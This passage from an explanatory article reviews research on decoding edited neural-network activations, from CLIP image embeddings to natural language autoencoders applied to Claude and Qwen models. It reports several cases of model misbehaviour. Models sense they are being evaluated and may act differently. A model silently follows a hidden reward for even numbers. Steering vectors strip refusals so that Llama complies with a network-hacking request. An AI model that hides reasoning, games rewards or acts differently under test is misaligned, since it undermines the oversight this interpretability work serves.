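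This is good evidence that the pictures reflect what the heads contribute, because pictures from a generator that drew flowers regardless of its input wouldn't have identified the right heads. The test covers only the main subject, though, so the generator could still be making up colours, backgrounds and smaller objects. The experiments used eight ImageNet photographs, and Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that magnifying an output may change its content and that the generator can add artefacts.

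The test also doesn't show that the pictures are necessary. Each head's direct contribution is part of CLIP's output, so one can compare it with the embedding of the word "flower". If that picked out the same heads, the 768 pictures would have been unnecessary for this task. Takatsuki and colleagues leave a comparison with such text-based methods to future work. The pictures would have a clearer advantage if nobody knew in advance which concept to look for.

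### Naming concepts from decoded pairs

The features of a sparse autoencoder don't come with names, and a common way to name one is to show a language model the pictures that activate it most. But if most of the people wearing glasses in those pictures are also old, the model may name the feature after the wrong attribute. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, tried to avoid this by using pairs of decoded pictures, one with the concept strong and one with it weak.

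To bring a concept to a chosen level a*, they change the embedding z to

z + v (a* − ⟨v,z⟩) / ‖v‖²,

where v is the concept's direction. With a target of 0 this is the erasing formula, except that dividing by the squared length makes it work for a v of any length. For z = (3, 4) and v = (2, 0), the edit adds (2, 0) × (−6) / 4 = (−3, 0) and gives (0, 4).

A diffusion decoder turns both versions into images, and a language model names the difference between them. GPT-4.1 then uses that name to predict which of up to 200 new, real images activate the feature. The table gives average F1 scores in percent, and guessing would score about 50.

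| Pictures | Model that names the concept | Only pictures with the concept | Plus random real pictures without it | Decoded pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated faces | GPT-4.1 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Computer-generated faces | Qwen3-VL | 52.9 | 66.9 | 64.7 |
| Tissue under a microscope | GPT-4.1 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 60.5 |
| Satellite images | GPT-4.1 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 65.2 |

Decoded pairs beat random real pictures in only one of the four rows, by 1.3 points. Meissen and colleagues argue that the method suits concepts one can add or remove locally, such as glasses or a hat. It is much less clear what a satellite image of open water should become without the water. This seems reasonable, but it doesn't explain the second row, where the faces were the same and decoded pairs still lost.

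Poor decoding may also contribute, although the re-encoding scores don't support this. The average cosine similarity was 0.75 for unedited faces and 0.84 for unedited satellite images, so the decoder apparently matched the satellite images better, though satellite images may simply be more alike. Meissen and colleagues don't report the same score for edited embeddings. Another possible explanation is that names based on artificial pictures fit real ones less well. The researchers could test this by showing the language model unedited reconstructions of the real pictures and checking whether the scores fall by a similar amount.

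Each approach succeeded on some concepts that the other missed. Of 512 features from the face pictures, 54 got a good name (an F1 above 75%) only from decoded pairs, 60 only from random real pictures, and 116 got one from each. Choosing the better name for each feature would raise the average F1 to 72.1%. Part of that gain is probably luck, because picking the higher of two noisy scores raises the average even when the names are equally good.

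Even a high score doesn't prove that a name is right. Suppose a feature detects glasses with an F1 of 0.9 but is named "old person". Suppose also that three-quarters of people with glasses are old, and three-quarters of old people wear glasses. Meissen and colleagues show that the wrong name would then score about 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. A feature that did detect old people, with an F1 of 0.675, would get the same score. The decoded pair could help tell these cases apart, since it might show glasses disappearing from a face that stays old. But if the decoder has also learned that glasses go with age, it may make the face younger when it removes them.

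### Editing CLIP embeddings

Some image generators, such as Kandinsky, draw from CLIP embeddings in normal use, so a picture decoded from an edited embedding also shows how the system behaves. If an edit meant to add a hat also makes the face older, the user gets an older face whether CLIP or the generator caused it. The cause still matters for claims about CLIP, because a search engine that uses the same embeddings might not be affected by the change that made the face older, or might be affected by a change that doesn't alter the generator's picture.

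Shirahama and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of captions and pictures occupy quite different parts of their shared space, which complicates using words to edit pictures. When they decoded the embeddings of 100 captions, the resulting pictures had nothing to do with the photographs the captions described. The caption embeddings were about five times as long as those of the photographs. Shortening them to the same length helped only a little, with the best matches still about 2.5 away in squared distance, compared with less than 0.1 for embeddings of real photographs from the same collection. The decoder worked well on photograph embeddings that they had made 20% longer or shorter, so length alone doesn't explain the failure.

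This doesn't rule out editing with the difference between two captions. Suppose every picture's embedding has 5 as its third number and every caption's has −5, while the first two numbers describe the content. Replacing a picture's embedding with a caption's would change the third number from 5 to −5. But subtracting the embedding of "a man" from that of "a man in a hat" gives a third number of 0, so adding the result to a picture's embedding leaves its 5 unchanged. In real embeddings, the gap between pictures and captions is unlikely to be this regular, so some of it may remain in the difference.

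Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, check their edits more thoroughly than most. They credit an earlier system, unCLIP, with the idea of generating images from CLIP embeddings and editing those embeddings. Their system, DiDAE, changes one concept at a time and keeps it within the range found in real data. The team used it to find out what a separate classifier relies on to tell freight cars from passenger cars. They count an edit only if the decoded image changes the classifier's prediction and re-encoding the image confirms that the intended concept changed.

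A concept that an automatic method had named "tracks" was near the top of the resulting list, with 40 confirmed changes of answer. The name was misleading, because the pictures showed a view straight down a receding track rather than rails in general. Another concept, named "bin", changed the body of the railway car, which is a good reason to change the label. Decoding helped here by showing what each direction was, since the classifier's answers showed only that it mattered.

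Bender and colleagues then used the edited pictures to train the classifier not to rely on tracks. Its accuracy, averaged over groups of pictures with and without tracks, rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the errors. The improvement supports their interpretation of the concept, but it is weaker evidence that each edit changed only the tracks. If the decoder also altered the windows, the classifier might have responded to those, and the edit would still have passed both checks.

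In some systems the picture can't serve as an independent check. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) trains concepts together with the component that translates them for an image generator. The training rewards concepts from which the generator can redraw the original picture, and redrawn pictures that a classifier labels like the original. A user can then turn a concept such as "yellow-coloured head" up or down and see how the bird in the picture changes. But the concepts look clear partly because training selected those that this generator can draw.

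DiDAE has a different limitation in detecting side effects. It recovers a noise pattern that lets the decoder redraw the original photograph, and it reuses that pattern to draw the edited picture. This keeps the two pictures comparable, but the pattern can contain details of the photograph that the embedding doesn't. If the trees behind a freight car look the same after the edit, they may have come from the noise pattern, so the match is poor evidence that the edit didn't change the embedding's information about trees.

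## Putting edited language-model activations into words

A language model already answers in words, so decoding its activations is worthwhile only if the decoder reveals something the answer leaves out. Some decoders write texts the model might have been reading, some answer a researcher's questions about an activation, and some describe it without being asked a question. In the best-known test on edited activations, from May 2026, the descriptions changed as predicted even where the model's own words didn't. But the activations the decoder read still contained the added vectors, so the result is hard to interpret.

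### Candidate inputs, answers and self-reports

*InverseScope* produces candidate inputs. If a model has read "John is a doctor", the method looks for other sentences with nearly the same activation, such as "Mary is a doctor". It samples a text x with a probability proportional to

k( D(enc(x), h) / ε ),

where D is again the distance, k is a function that shrinks as the distance grows, and ε sets how close a text has to be. The set of equivalent inputs that Huang and colleagues defined is the special case where k is 1 up to a threshold and 0 beyond it. The samples come from a small language model trained on the kind of text under study, such as translation exercises. In a test on GPT-2, 3.5% of the samples missed the threshold on average, compared with 10.2% for the generator that Huang and colleagues had built. At the worst of 144 places in the network, nearly a third still missed it.

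*InverseScope* then calculates a feature consistency rate, the share of samples that match the original text on some feature. If 19 of 20 samples near "John is a doctor" are about doctors, but only 10 are about men, the activation seems to contain the profession but not the gender. To check an edit, a researcher could sample near the edited activation and calculate the same rates. If the samples went from 95% doctors to a mix of jobs, the edit would have blurred the profession instead of replacing it, which a single decoded sentence couldn't show. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 also found that whole sentences can form linear analogies like the one between "king" and "queen", which is encouraging for decoding simple vector edits.

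An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* demonstrates this on a model trained to play Taboo, a game in which it gives hints for a secret word without saying it. The oracle receives only the model's activations and is asked for the word.

But the wording of the question can affect the answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles of their own, simple rewordings shifted the scores by up to 10%. Asked to explain a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason about brand names being memorable. The researchers consider an unprompted description stronger evidence, because there is no question to lead the decoder to a plausible but invented answer.

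Researchers can also ask the edited model itself. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, that researchers might inject a "thought" into their activations. On some trials, Lindsey then added a concept's steering vector and asked whether the model detected anything. When the vector was made from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 answered that there seemed to be an injected thought related to loudness or shouting. It said this before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

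Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The yes-or-no question matters because a "love" vector could make a model finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" without detecting anything unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that detecting an injection and naming the concept depend on largely separate mechanisms. It also reports moderate detection rates in open models and no false alarms, so a "yes" is good evidence of an edit. A "no" is very weak evidence that there was no edit, since the Claude models missed around four in five. The edited network also writes the self-report, so the edit may distort it.

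### How a natural language autoencoder works

Anthropic's decoder writes descriptions. As described earlier, it consists of two copies of the language model that train together, and each activation goes through these steps:

1. The program copies the activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and rescales it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt asking for a description. The activation takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer writes a description z, usually four or five short passages.
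3. The second copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ of the original.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the estimate.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better estimates more likely.

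This loss is low for any text that the reconstructor can turn back into h, even if a person can't understand it. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 summarised what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each of a set of text snippets. The verbalizer first learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. A penalty then discouraged the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the summaries.

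The summaries used for the warm start are another model's guesses about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that using them introduces unknown biases, and a different starting point might lead to different descriptions.

They measure quality as the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation).

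If activations are typically a squared distance of 10 from their mean and the reconstruction has a squared error of 3, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. This fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. So a description leaves out a good part of what distinguishes one activation from another, and an edit that changes only that part won't show up in the description.

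Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the two copies were using a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### False details and reliable themes

However, the descriptions are often wrong when read literally. For example, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, includes a description of a rhyming couplet about a carrot. The description quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt.

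Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract the checkable claims from many descriptions and compare them with the original texts. Claims about the theme, such as "historical records of a Korean dynasty", were right more often than claims about a named person or an exact quotation. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and repetition. With more training, the reconstructions improved but the share of false claims stayed roughly the same.

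Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that we should expect this from the loss. A description scores well if it helps the reconstructor find the right activation, whether or not it is true. For example, a description might mention words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and add that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of those words is enough to locate the activation, replacing the claim about bad news with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the score.

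Some of the evidence supports the descriptions. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from them, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Claims that are close to the truth apparently help the reconstructor. The trend was noisy, and every claim in the test was about the text, so the test doesn't show how accurately the descriptions report the model's plans or beliefs.

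Another researcher independently developed a very similar method, cycle-consistent activation oracles. Its early results show that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about the text. The reconstructed activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, which was enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases. But one description of a text about Alice giving apples to Bob said that Sarah was giving away marbles. On short sums, the decoder mostly wrote numbers like 5 or 10 regardless of the answer, even though a linear probe could recover the answer's first digit perfectly from the same activations on problems of medium difficulty.

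A change from Alice to Sarah or from apples to marbles in the decoded text is poor evidence of what an edit did, since the decoder makes such changes even without an edit. It might also fail to show an edit that turned a 3 into a 7. An edit that turned a story about a gift into one about a theft would be a fairer test.

Training a decoder to make fewer false claims can make it worse at detecting edits. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* added a short final stage of training in which a judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. The descriptions became much more accurate, but they less often mentioned concepts added by steering. The judge checked claims against the text and its likely continuations. Added concepts don't appear in either, so the decoder may have learned to leave out whatever doesn't fit the text.

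Using the judge throughout training made the descriptions vague. One text described a Korean language event whose winner would receive Cornell gift cards. The ordinary decoder wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the decoder trained with the judge mentioned only a "likely university setting". The vaguer description is less likely to be wrong, but it wouldn't reveal an edit that moved the event to another university.

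### Adding "this is an evaluation"

Language models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, and they may behave differently as a result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their decoder could detect this suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 when the model didn't write it down. In one test, they edited the activations to make the suspicion stronger or weaker.

To make the steering vectors, they ran the model on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched prompt without that information, then took the difference between the activations at every layer. They added the vectors at every layer while the model worked on six evaluations, using strengths of +0.1 and −0.1, which had generally kept the model coherent in an earlier audit. A strength of 1 corresponds to the average length of an activation at the middle layer.

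To score a response, the researchers decoded the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens, and a language model judged whether each description indicated awareness of an evaluation. The response counted as aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them. A separate judge checked whether the model had written about being tested.

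On all six evaluations, the positive strength increased the share of aware responses and the negative strength reduced it. This was true even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two sets of exam questions on which the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In a reanalysis of the earlier audit, which had tried strengths from 0 to −0.1 on nine evaluations, six showed almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, awareness fell steadily with stronger negative steering, both in the descriptions and in what the model wrote.

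The sizes of these changes are hard to interpret because a response counts as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions. If the judge flagged 0.1% of descriptions, independently of each other, 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of responses would count as aware. If it flagged 1%, 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39% would. A change in fewer than one description in a hundred could therefore change the percentage of aware responses a lot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only to compare conditions.

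A more serious problem is that the decoder's input contained the edit, since the residual stream carries added vectors to later layers. Each vector was only a tenth as long as an average activation at the middle layer, but ten of them pointing in the same direction would add up to that full length. The vectors for different layers probably didn't line up that well, and the network may have removed part of them. Even so, a decoder that detected only the added vectors could have passed this test, whether or not the network used them.

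The decoder's output may also reflect the wording of the responses. The steered model wrote them, and a vector for "this is a test" might have made them sound more like exam answers without explicitly mentioning a test.

The published test compares steered runs only with unsteered ones. Three more comparisons would help separate these explanations. Subtracting the added vectors before decoding would show whether the network had responded to them. Running the finished responses through the model again without steering, as Ferrara did for the "pain" direction, would measure the effect of the wording. Adding vectors of the same length for an unrelated concept would show whether the descriptions mention tests whenever something disturbs the model.

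Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were testing the decoder rather than the edit, and two of their other tests avoid the problem because they add no vectors. In one, they compared evaluations with ordinary use. Anthropic reports that the descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of conversations with real users. In the other, they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some differences were small enough to be noise.

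Šekrst and Geld accept that the decoder tracks something that differs between tests and ordinary use. But they point out that the measurements would have changed in the same way if the model represented "this prompt looks artificial" or "this is formatted like a benchmark". That seems right, because a model can represent exam formatting without representing that it is being tested.

The decoder can also miss awareness of being tested that the model states in its response. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote about being tested more often than the descriptions indicated. The 50 randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant sentence in a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such a sentence didn't mention a test. So a description that doesn't mention a concept is weak evidence that an edit removed it.

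The steering test shows that decoding can detect an edit that one measure of behaviour misses. That measure covered only whether the model wrote about being tested, so the edit could still have changed its answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that asking the model whether the transcript came from an evaluation might work too.

### Naming the added concept

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* uses a wider range of edits. For each of 58 concepts, the experimenters built a steering vector from 64 pairs of passages. They added it at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B while the model processed 48 web documents, and a judge decided whether each decoded description mentioned the concept. Descriptions from a decoder that used layers 8 to 35 together mentioned the added concept more often than those from the standard decoder, which was trained on layer 24 alone. The experimenters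 considered this unsurprising because the wider range includes layer 12, where they added the vector.

They left out one more concept, xylophones, because its vector didn't make the model write about xylophones. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but such vectors could help answer the question that the evaluation-awareness test left open. If the descriptions mentioned xylophones when the model's text never did, the decoder would probably be detecting the vector itself. One example wouldn't be enough, but a collection of failed steering vectors could be a very useful control.

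De Schamphelaere and colleagues decoded steering vectors without first adding them to an activation. They made difference-of-means vectors for 334 concepts from AXBENCH. For each vector, a judge read eight decoded texts and chose the concept from ten options. It chose correctly for 95.8% of vectors with their inverter and 92.8% with a natural language autoencoder, a difference that could be due to chance. When the judge instead read text that the model had written while steered with the vector, it chose correctly for 85.6%.

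This is a rare direct comparison between decoding and behaviour, and decoding did better. But for 119 vectors trained to change the model's behaviour, the steered text did about as well as either decoder, at 86.8% against 83.7% for the inverter and 85.7% for the autoencoder. Decoding may be most useful for vectors that represent a concept clearly but steer poorly, and AXBENCH had already found many such directions.

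The comparison also covers only the intended concept. The judge had to choose one of ten options, so it couldn't have reported, for example, that a vector for formality also contained something about lawyers. And because the vector was decoded alone, the results don't show how it would change a particular activation. The same edit can change one activation a lot and hardly affect another that already contains the concept.

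Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to decoding an edited activation, although they describe their experiment as a test of word analogies. Paris is to France as Rome is to Italy, so they decoded

h(Rome) + h(France) − h(Paris).

One edited activation is the activation for "Rome" plus a capital-to-country steering vector taken from a single example. The experiments covered about 30,000 such combinations on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

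At the position of the word itself, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target (Italy in this example). The subtracted word, Paris, almost never appeared. The original word, Rome, appeared in 45–78% of descriptions, and France in 27–34%. France appeared because the vector, meant to represent "the country of this capital", also carries some of the country it was made from. Averaging over many pairs of capitals and countries should reduce this, which is one reason to build steering vectors from more than one example.

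Blasi Núñez and colleagues also decoded the unedited activations, because the description of "Rome" might mention Italy even without the edit. When the unedited description never mentioned the target, the edited one still did 77–82% of the time. Descriptions that mentioned neither Rome nor France named Italy even more often, in 91–95% of cases, which is evidence against the decoder writing about Rome and France first and then drifting to Italy.

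These controls don't rule out every shortcut. The decoder is a full language model that has learned that Rome is the capital of Italy. If it could detect "Rome", "country" and "not a capital" in the combined activation, it could work out the answer without writing the intermediate steps. We also don't know whether the original model would have written about Italy, because the experiment ended with the description.

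The results were less consistent at later tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, 54% of descriptions named the target at the token just after the word. One token later, none of the models' descriptions named any of the four words. The rate recovered only in the largest model, where 87% of descriptions named the target at the end of the prompt. Someone checking at the wrong token could easily have concluded that the arithmetic had no effect.

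### Turning an edited description into a steering vector

Researchers can also use the reconstructor to turn an edited description into an activation edit. They change the words of a description, convert both versions into activations, and use the difference as a steering vector. If the steered model behaves as the new description implies, this is some evidence that the original description was related to what the model was computing.

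Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the carrot couplet. The first line ends with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". At the line break between them, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then added

α ‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

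to the activation h at the line break. AR is the reconstructor, and α sets the length of the added vector relative to h. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other cancels much of what both get wrong, as in the sparse autoencoder edit described earlier.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped writing "rabbit". It ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about equally often, and the researchers put the overall success rate at roughly 50%. Some other completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens, that it may matter more at a different layer, or that the reconstruction may preserve it imperfectly.

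They acknowledge that a vector made from the word "mouse" might make "mouse" more likely in any sentence. One could test whether the edit changed a plan by adding the same vector in a poem with a different rhyme and seeing whether mice appear there too.

Replacing the activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference, didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. Replacement worked consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with a decoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The failure in Opus resembles what Shih and colleagues found with Function Vectors, where copying in a natural activation did nothing but a much longer vector worked. The added vector may have succeeded in Opus partly because it was so large. At a strength of 0.5, it was half as long as the activation, which is probably much more than a change of rhyme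 would naturally cause.

Their other experiment did not name the desired output. The system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. Without the code, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. At the last token of the line of code, the descriptions said that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions, averaged the resulting vectors and added the average at that token only. They repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions.

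The edit increased the share of odd answers more than a random vector did. Every answer was still a number, so the edit hadn't simply made the model incoherent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured a belief about the reward that the model held before choosing its answer. Unlike "mouse", the word "penalty" doesn't favour any particular answer by itself.

Šekrst and Geld propose a weaker interpretation. The vector carries the content of the edited text, so the model may respond much as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. If so, the activation influences the choice, but it could represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers rather than a belief.

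A simpler explanation is that the vector only removed the information about the reward. That would produce the same result, because the model gives odd numbers whenever there is no reward for even ones. A random vector is a poor control for this because it would probably leave most of that information in place. A better test would change the description to say that multiples of seven earn a reward. If the model then answered 49 or 63, the edit would have given it new information rather than only deleting the old. The original effect is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the code altered how often the model gave even numbers, and the setup couldn't be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

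Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, ran a more convincing version of the experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. At the end of a paragraph, the model either continues the solution or begins to doubt it with a word like "Wait". Each description ends with a prediction of what comes next. Vitenko changed this prediction to either doubt or continuation and added the resulting vector once, scaled to a quarter of the activation's length. The table shows how often the next paragraph began with doubt.

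| Added vector | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Description edited to predict doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Description edited to predict continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The two edits have opposite effects, and neither looks like the effect of the random vector. General disturbance can't easily explain that. Vitenko chose a low strength because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt.

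Vitenko then averaged the "continue" vectors from 35 places in a single solution and added the result at paragraph breaks in other problems. On a standard set of school maths questions, this shortened the model's output by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, it lowered accuracy by between 3 and 7 points across models of four sizes. An averaged vector made from the "doubt" edits didn't increase doubt, even though the individual edits had, so the effect of an averaged vector can't be reliably predicted from the words used to make it.

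Successful steering doesn't mean the descriptions are accurate. Vitenko's decoder explained 63% of the variance on web pages and chats but only 30% on the model's reasoning, where the steering took place. One description correctly indicated that the model had run into a contradiction but also quoted a sentence the model had never written.

The vector depends only on the two texts given to the reconstructor. Someone could write both by hand, without decoding any activation, and the resulting difference vector might steer the model just as well. Vitenko acknowledges not having tested this. If handwritten texts did work as well, the experiments would show that the reconstructor can turn words into useful directions, but they would be much weaker evidence that the verbalizer had described the original activation correctly.

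## Edited activations that no real input produces

A trained decoder learns from activations that the network produced on real inputs, and a lookup returns one of them. An edit can create an activation unlike any the network produced on those inputs. The Function Vectors that worked were far longer than natural changes, and Neukirch and colleagues suspected that strengthened concepts took their decoder outside its training data. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves more generally that a steered activation in a language model almost certainly matches no prompt. But the theorem also covers edits far too small to matter, so we can't use it to determine when a decoding becomes unreliable.

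### Why no prompt matches exactly

The proof builds on a result by Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They show that two different prompts practically never give a language model the same activation at their last token. (A mapping with this property is injective.) For two prompts s and s′, let

g(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

be the squared distance between their last-token activations when the model has parameters θ. A transformer consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials and similarly smooth operations, which makes g a real-analytic function, one that equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, in the way that a curve has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the parameters for which g isn't zero, which rules out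 the first possibility. Randomly chosen starting parameters therefore make the two prompts collide with probability zero, and training by gradient descent doesn't change this.

They also looked for collisions in real models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same activation. The closest pair in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.129 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no match.

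This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, whose counting network treated "g" as interchangeable with "c" or "m". Both results can be right, because Huang and colleagues count two activations as equivalent if they are close enough. The letter may still change the activation, but by too little for the later layers to use.

If every prompt has its own activations, one can in principle recover the prompt exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the activations at every position of one layer:

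1. Run the model on candidate first tokens until one gives the observed activation at the first position.
2. Keep that token and try candidates for the second position in the same way.
3. Continue until the end of the prompt.

This works because an activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it. SipIt needs no training and uses gradients to try likely tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts, in 28 seconds on average.

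Suppose we steer one token by adding a vector to its activation r. The result equals the activation r′ of some other prompt only if the vector is exactly r′ − r. Prompts are countable (they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), so there are only countably many such vectors. A vector drawn at random from a continuous distribution equals one of them with probability zero.

A real steering vector, such as a difference of means, is computed from the model's own activations, so it isn't random. For these vectors, Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument about real-analytic functions to the distance between a steered activation and a natural one. They also show that a vector chosen to turn one prompt's activation into another's at one token will almost surely fail to do so at the next. Their proof assumes that the prompts used to build the vector don't all share a token at any position. Chat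 models usually wrap every prompt in the same opening and closing tokens, which violates this assumption as stated. The conclusion probably still holds, because tokens that both sets of prompts share should largely cancel when the means are subtracted.

Mishra and colleagues ran SipIt on three models with up to about a billion parameters. They steered activations to stop the models refusing ten harmful requests and to give them an "evil" persona on ten ordinary questions. SipIt recovered the prompts from unedited activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. This failure is not very surprising, because the first position has only as many natural activations as the vocabulary has tokens (roughly 128,000 for Llama), and almost any vector would miss them all.

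In their next test, they took the nearest token at each position instead of requiring a match, and this usually gave back the original prompt word for word. In one case, steering had made Llama comply with a request for a program to hack into a secure network. The nearest prompt was the same request, apart from a special token at the end, and the model refused it as usual. A decoder that worked this way would show no change, even though the edit had reversed the model's answer.

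Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test question. With enough examples Llama stopped refusing, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. A prompt can therefore produce behaviour similar to steering without matching its activations. Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering isn't evidence that a prompt could do the same. In five of the seven models they tested, forcing the answer to begin with "Here" prevented refusals almost as often as steering did.

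### Exact matches and close ones

The theorem applies to a steering vector of any length, even one a billionth as long as the activation. With a vector that small, the edited activation would not exactly match one from any prompt, but any reasonable decoder should produce the same output for it as for the original. The important question is how close the edited activation is to natural ones, which Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

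According to Nikolaou and colleagues, SipIt still returns the original prompt when the edit is very small. At each position, different candidate tokens would give different activations, and SipIt returns the original prompt as long as the edit is shorter than half the smallest distance between any two of these activations.

Much larger edits can also lead back to the original. The edited activation r + v is closer to another natural activation r′ than to r only if

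⟨v, u⟩ > ½ ‖r′ − r‖,

where u is the direction from r to r′, rescaled to length 1. Take r = (0, 0), r′ = (4, 0) and v = (0, 10). The edit is two and a half times as long as the distance between the two natural activations, but the result is still 10 away from r and 10.8 away from r′. This probably explains why even strong steering led back to the original prompt. The vectors apparently pointed in directions in which swapping one word for another hardly moves the activation.

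A nearest-match decoder can also distort an edit that it does register. Suppose every natural activation lies on the line through (0, 0) and (3, 4), so that the two numbers always rise and fall together. Erasing the first number from (3, 4) gives (0, 4), which isn't on the line. To find the nearest point that is, we multiply (3, 4) by

⟨(0, 4), (3, 4)⟩ / ‖(3, 4)‖² = 16/25 = 0.64,

which gives (1.92, 2.56).

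| Activation | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3 | 4 |
| After erasing the first number | 0 | 4 |
| Nearest natural activation to the edited one | 1.92 | 2.56 |

The edit removed the first number completely and left the second unchanged, but the decoding shows both falling by 36%. If the first number stood for gender and the second for profession, we would wrongly conclude that the edit removed only part of the gender information and just as much of the profession information.

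Only some of the usual controls help here. The no-edit reconstruction doesn't reveal the problem, because (3, 4) is on the line and is reconstructed perfectly. A random edit of the same length could mislead. Adding (−2.4, 1.8) gives (0.6, 5.8), whose nearest natural point is the original (3, 4), so this edit would appear to do nothing and the erasure would look unusually harmful by comparison. Re-encoding reveals the problem, because the decoded point is 2.4 away from the edited activation, while the distance for the unedited activation is 0. But the cosine similarity between (0, 4) and (1.92, 2.56) is still 0.8, a respectable score for a text inverter, and it looks bad only when compared with the unedited activation's score of 1.

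Trained decoders don't simply return the nearest natural input, and some may handle unfamiliar combinations. In Saillenfest's results, however, the inverter reproduced gender far less reliably after a difference-of-means edit than after a change to the text itself. This may be because no real text produces the edited activations, but the edit may also have been too weak.

### When leaving the natural range matters to the network

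An unnatural activation isn't necessarily a problem for the network. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured how far activations in Llama-based models move from their natural distribution under three common operations: mean-difference vectors, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which part of an activation holds a variable and swaps that part between inputs. All three moved activations away from that distribution, often while the model behaved as intended.

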